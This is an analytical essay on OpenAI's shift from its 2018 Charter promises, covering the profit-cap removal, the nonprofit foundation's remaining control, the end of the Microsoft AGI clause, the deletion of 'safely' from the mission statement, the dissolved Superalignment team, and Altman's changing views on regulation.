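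Tech Brew attributes the story to Amodei's notes. Notes are more reliable than memory alone, but Amodei now leads OpenAI's main competitor, and the account doesn't include the text of the contract. It is safer to treat the veto as a serious allegation than as a fact.

If Microsoft did have a veto, it would have damaged OpenAI's offer to merge, published only three months earlier, more than the Charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting. A merger would have needed Microsoft's consent, but OpenAI could have kept the Charter's promise without one, by ending a project and lending a rival its researchers and computers.

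### The end of the profit cap

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count, before agreeing not to object, but they did not preserve the caps on investors' returns.

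OpenAI gave two reasons for removing the caps. Altman told employees in May 2025 that the old structure had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of the structure, according to a letter quoted by the newsletter Obsolete. Obsolete objected that Bloomberg had described a recent funding round as oversubscribed, though the structure could still have deterred some investors.

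Investors did put pressure on OpenAI to restructure. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) explains that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company converted to a structure without caps on investors' returns. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, could take back $10 billion of a later $30 billion investment under a similar condition.

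Altman's reason is the weaker of the two. A cap costs investors money only if OpenAI earns more than the cap allows. If competition had made enormous profits less likely, investors had less to lose from the caps than in 2019.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. It had previously owned about 2%, with a right to everything above the caps. Whether it gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI turns out to be. If *C* is the most that investors could have received under the caps and *P* is OpenAI's total profit, the nonprofit would have had roughly *P* − *C* under the old rules and has 0.26*P* under the new ones. The two are equal when

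*P* = *C* ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*

The best public figure for *C* comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to about $100 billion. At that figure, the break-even point is $135 billion. If OpenAI makes $1 trillion, the nonprofit will receive $260 billion, instead of the $900 billion it would have received under the caps. The calculation leaves out later investors, whose caps would raise the break-even point, and the nonprofit's small share of profits below the caps.

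Without the caps, the foundation is therefore better off if OpenAI becomes a merely very successful company, but much worse off if it earns what Brockman told Congress AGI might be worth. The caps that OpenAI abandoned were meant for the second case, though nobody yet knows whether it will arise.

As partial compensation, OpenAI also gave the foundation a warrant, a right to additional shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or by an average of 16.6% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't value it. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

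### What the nonprofit still controls

The foundation owns 26% of OpenAI's ordinary shares, but it also holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It would keep that power even if its stake shrank to 5%. Several accounts of the restructuring confuse share ownership with control. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the foundation "ceded 74% control", and an article on the website of The Fletcher School (2026) made nearly the same claim.

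The nonprofit's control is still weaker than before. Until 2025 it managed the company, and managers had to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Now the directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, but they balance it against shareholders' financial interests in other decisions. Not For Private Gain criticized the stricter rule for not covering areas such as lobbying, where commercial interests and the mission could easily diverge. Obsolete had found earlier that no Delaware company of this type had ever been held liable for neglecting its public purpose, so the duty to balance may not restrain the directors much.

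The appointment power also matters less than it seems, because almost the same people sit on both boards. When the deal closed, only one director served on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and the agreement with California requires a second within a year. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be voted in favor.

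The new arrangement is firmer in one respect, because the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. None of the promises of 2018 or 2019 named a body with the power to stop a particular product. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. But OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that describes the committee's powers in full, and part-time directors will need their own staff to judge models made by a company with thousands of employees.

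The nonprofit lost its claim to AGI in stages. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profits for early investors, a test that has little in common with the Charter's definition. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any announcement of AGI, and they extended Microsoft's rights to AGI technology. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Brockman confirmed in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

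This meant that two companies with billions of dollars at stake no longer had to decide what counts as AGI, which they were poorly placed to do. It also removed the last arrangement that would have required OpenAI's business to change when AGI arrived.

### The word "safely"

OpenAI's mission statement in its tax filings went through six versions in nine years. In the latest, for 2024, OpenAI kept little besides the aim "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The statement no longer includes the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", the goal of deploying safe AI responsibly, or the word "safely".

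Willison (2026) compared the filings line by line in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI added the word "safely" only in 2022. Gioino wrongly reported that it had appeared in every filing before the 2024 version. The statements before 2022 did refer to building "safe" AI, so the 2024 version is the first without any reference to safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University who drew attention to the change, fears that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it.

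OpenAI replied that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". It has a point, because the new statement repeats the mission sentence from the 2018 Charter almost word for word, and the Charter doesn't mention safety until the next sentence. Deleting the reference to safety also matters less legally than it would have before the restructuring, which wrote safety duties into the company's certificate of incorporation. Deleting the reference to financial return made the statement more accurate, since OpenAI needed to generate one by the end of 2024.

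### Publishing less

The Charter's forecast that OpenAI would publish less came true most visibly in March 2023, when the company withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its technical report on the model. OpenAI cited the safety implications of large models, as the Charter had predicted, but also "the competitive landscape", which the Charter had not given as a reason for publishing less.

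Withholding research for safety can lead to different decisions than withholding it to protect a competitive lead. If OpenAI withheld only what was dangerous, it could still publish harmless methods that rivals would find useful, and it could share dangerous details privately with safety researchers, as it did with the larger GPT-2 models. A company protecting its lead has reason to keep both the methods and the details to itself.

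In 2026 Altman called the worry over GPT-2 "misplaced", which makes the safety reason for publishing less look weaker in hindsight. Iterative deployment, which he traced to that episode, doesn't make up for publishing less, because people can learn how a product behaves without learning how OpenAI made it.

### Audits, slowing down and the alignment team

OpenAI had promised to discuss independent audits in more detail during 2023. That July it joined six other companies in a voluntary agreement with the White House that included testing by outside experts before release. Such testing is less than an audit if an auditor can demand a company's records and publish unfavorable findings.

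Two episodes from 2026 show how much still depends on OpenAI's consent. In July, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that OpenAI had altered its plans during a "collaborative back and forth" with the Trump administration before releasing its newest models. The review evidently had some effect, but Altman did not say what had changed, so the public could not tell what officials had found. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the two companies had dropped a plan to examine each other's models that had reached the contract stage. Ehsan saw this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape.

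That failure also bears on OpenAI's expectation that developers would have to coordinate to slow down at critical points. One company's restraint has some value, but coordination requires a rival to accept the same limits. Testing each other's models is a much smaller concession than delaying them. If OpenAI and Anthropic could not complete a contract for testing, they would probably need a government or some other third party to arrange a delay. "Our principles" allows for that, since Altman listed governments and international agencies among those OpenAI might have to work with before going further.

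The agreement with California expressly lets OpenAI's safety committee halt the release of a model, but does not spell out a power to stop the company from training one. OpenAI's February 2023 promise to change its plans if the dangers grew had the same limit. A committee that could act only at release would be too late if a dangerous model escaped its developers' control before then.

OpenAI dropped its most specific safety promise fastest. It had promised the Superalignment team 20% of its 2023 computing power, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI kept the goal of automating alignment research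 and said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. That could in principle be a better way to organise the research, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the researchers are getting the promised share.

### What OpenAI asked of governments

Altman's support for regulation has varied with the kind of regulation and the year. In May 2023 he asked senators to license powerful models. Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed system that required companies to get government approval in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". At a summit in India in February 2026, he called for "urgent" regulation.

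Tech Trenches accuses Altman of giving the same Senate committee opposite testimony depending on his market share, but the two hearings were before different committees, and Cruz had described the worst version of the idea. Still, a licence is a form of approval in advance, so Altman had at least become much less willing to defend his own proposal. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had never promised to support a particular law. The proposal for an international inspectorate has also become less prominent. "Our principles" describes international agencies as partners that OpenAI expects to collaborate with, and Altman did not repeat the 2023 suggestion that one of them should inspect its systems.

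His ideas about sharing wealth have become vaguer too. In 2021 he proposed a tax rate, a phase-in rule and a payment to every American adult. In 2026 he wrote that governments "may need to consider new economic models" and that the world needs a huge amount of AI infrastructure to make AI cheap. His emphasis has moved from giving people shares in companies to giving them access to computing power. He also cited his belief in universal prosperity to explain why OpenAI was buying so much computing power "while our revenue is relatively small".

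The foundation's stake is the closest existing thing to the American Equity Fund. Under Altman's 2021 plan, OpenAI would have given the fund new shares worth 2.5% of the company every year. The existing owners would have kept 97.5% of the company after one year and 0.975¹², or about 74%, after twelve. The fund would therefore have taken twelve years to acquire the 26% that the foundation received at once.

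The fund in Altman's 2021 plan would have given shares to American adults, who could have chosen to save them. The foundation holds its shares itself and decides how to use them. It has announced that it will spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on technical protection against AI's risks, but it had set no timetable when it completed the restructuring. People outside the United States may benefit from that spending, though they would not have benefited under the 2021 plan. But the foundation's holding does not give any member of the public a share in OpenAI.
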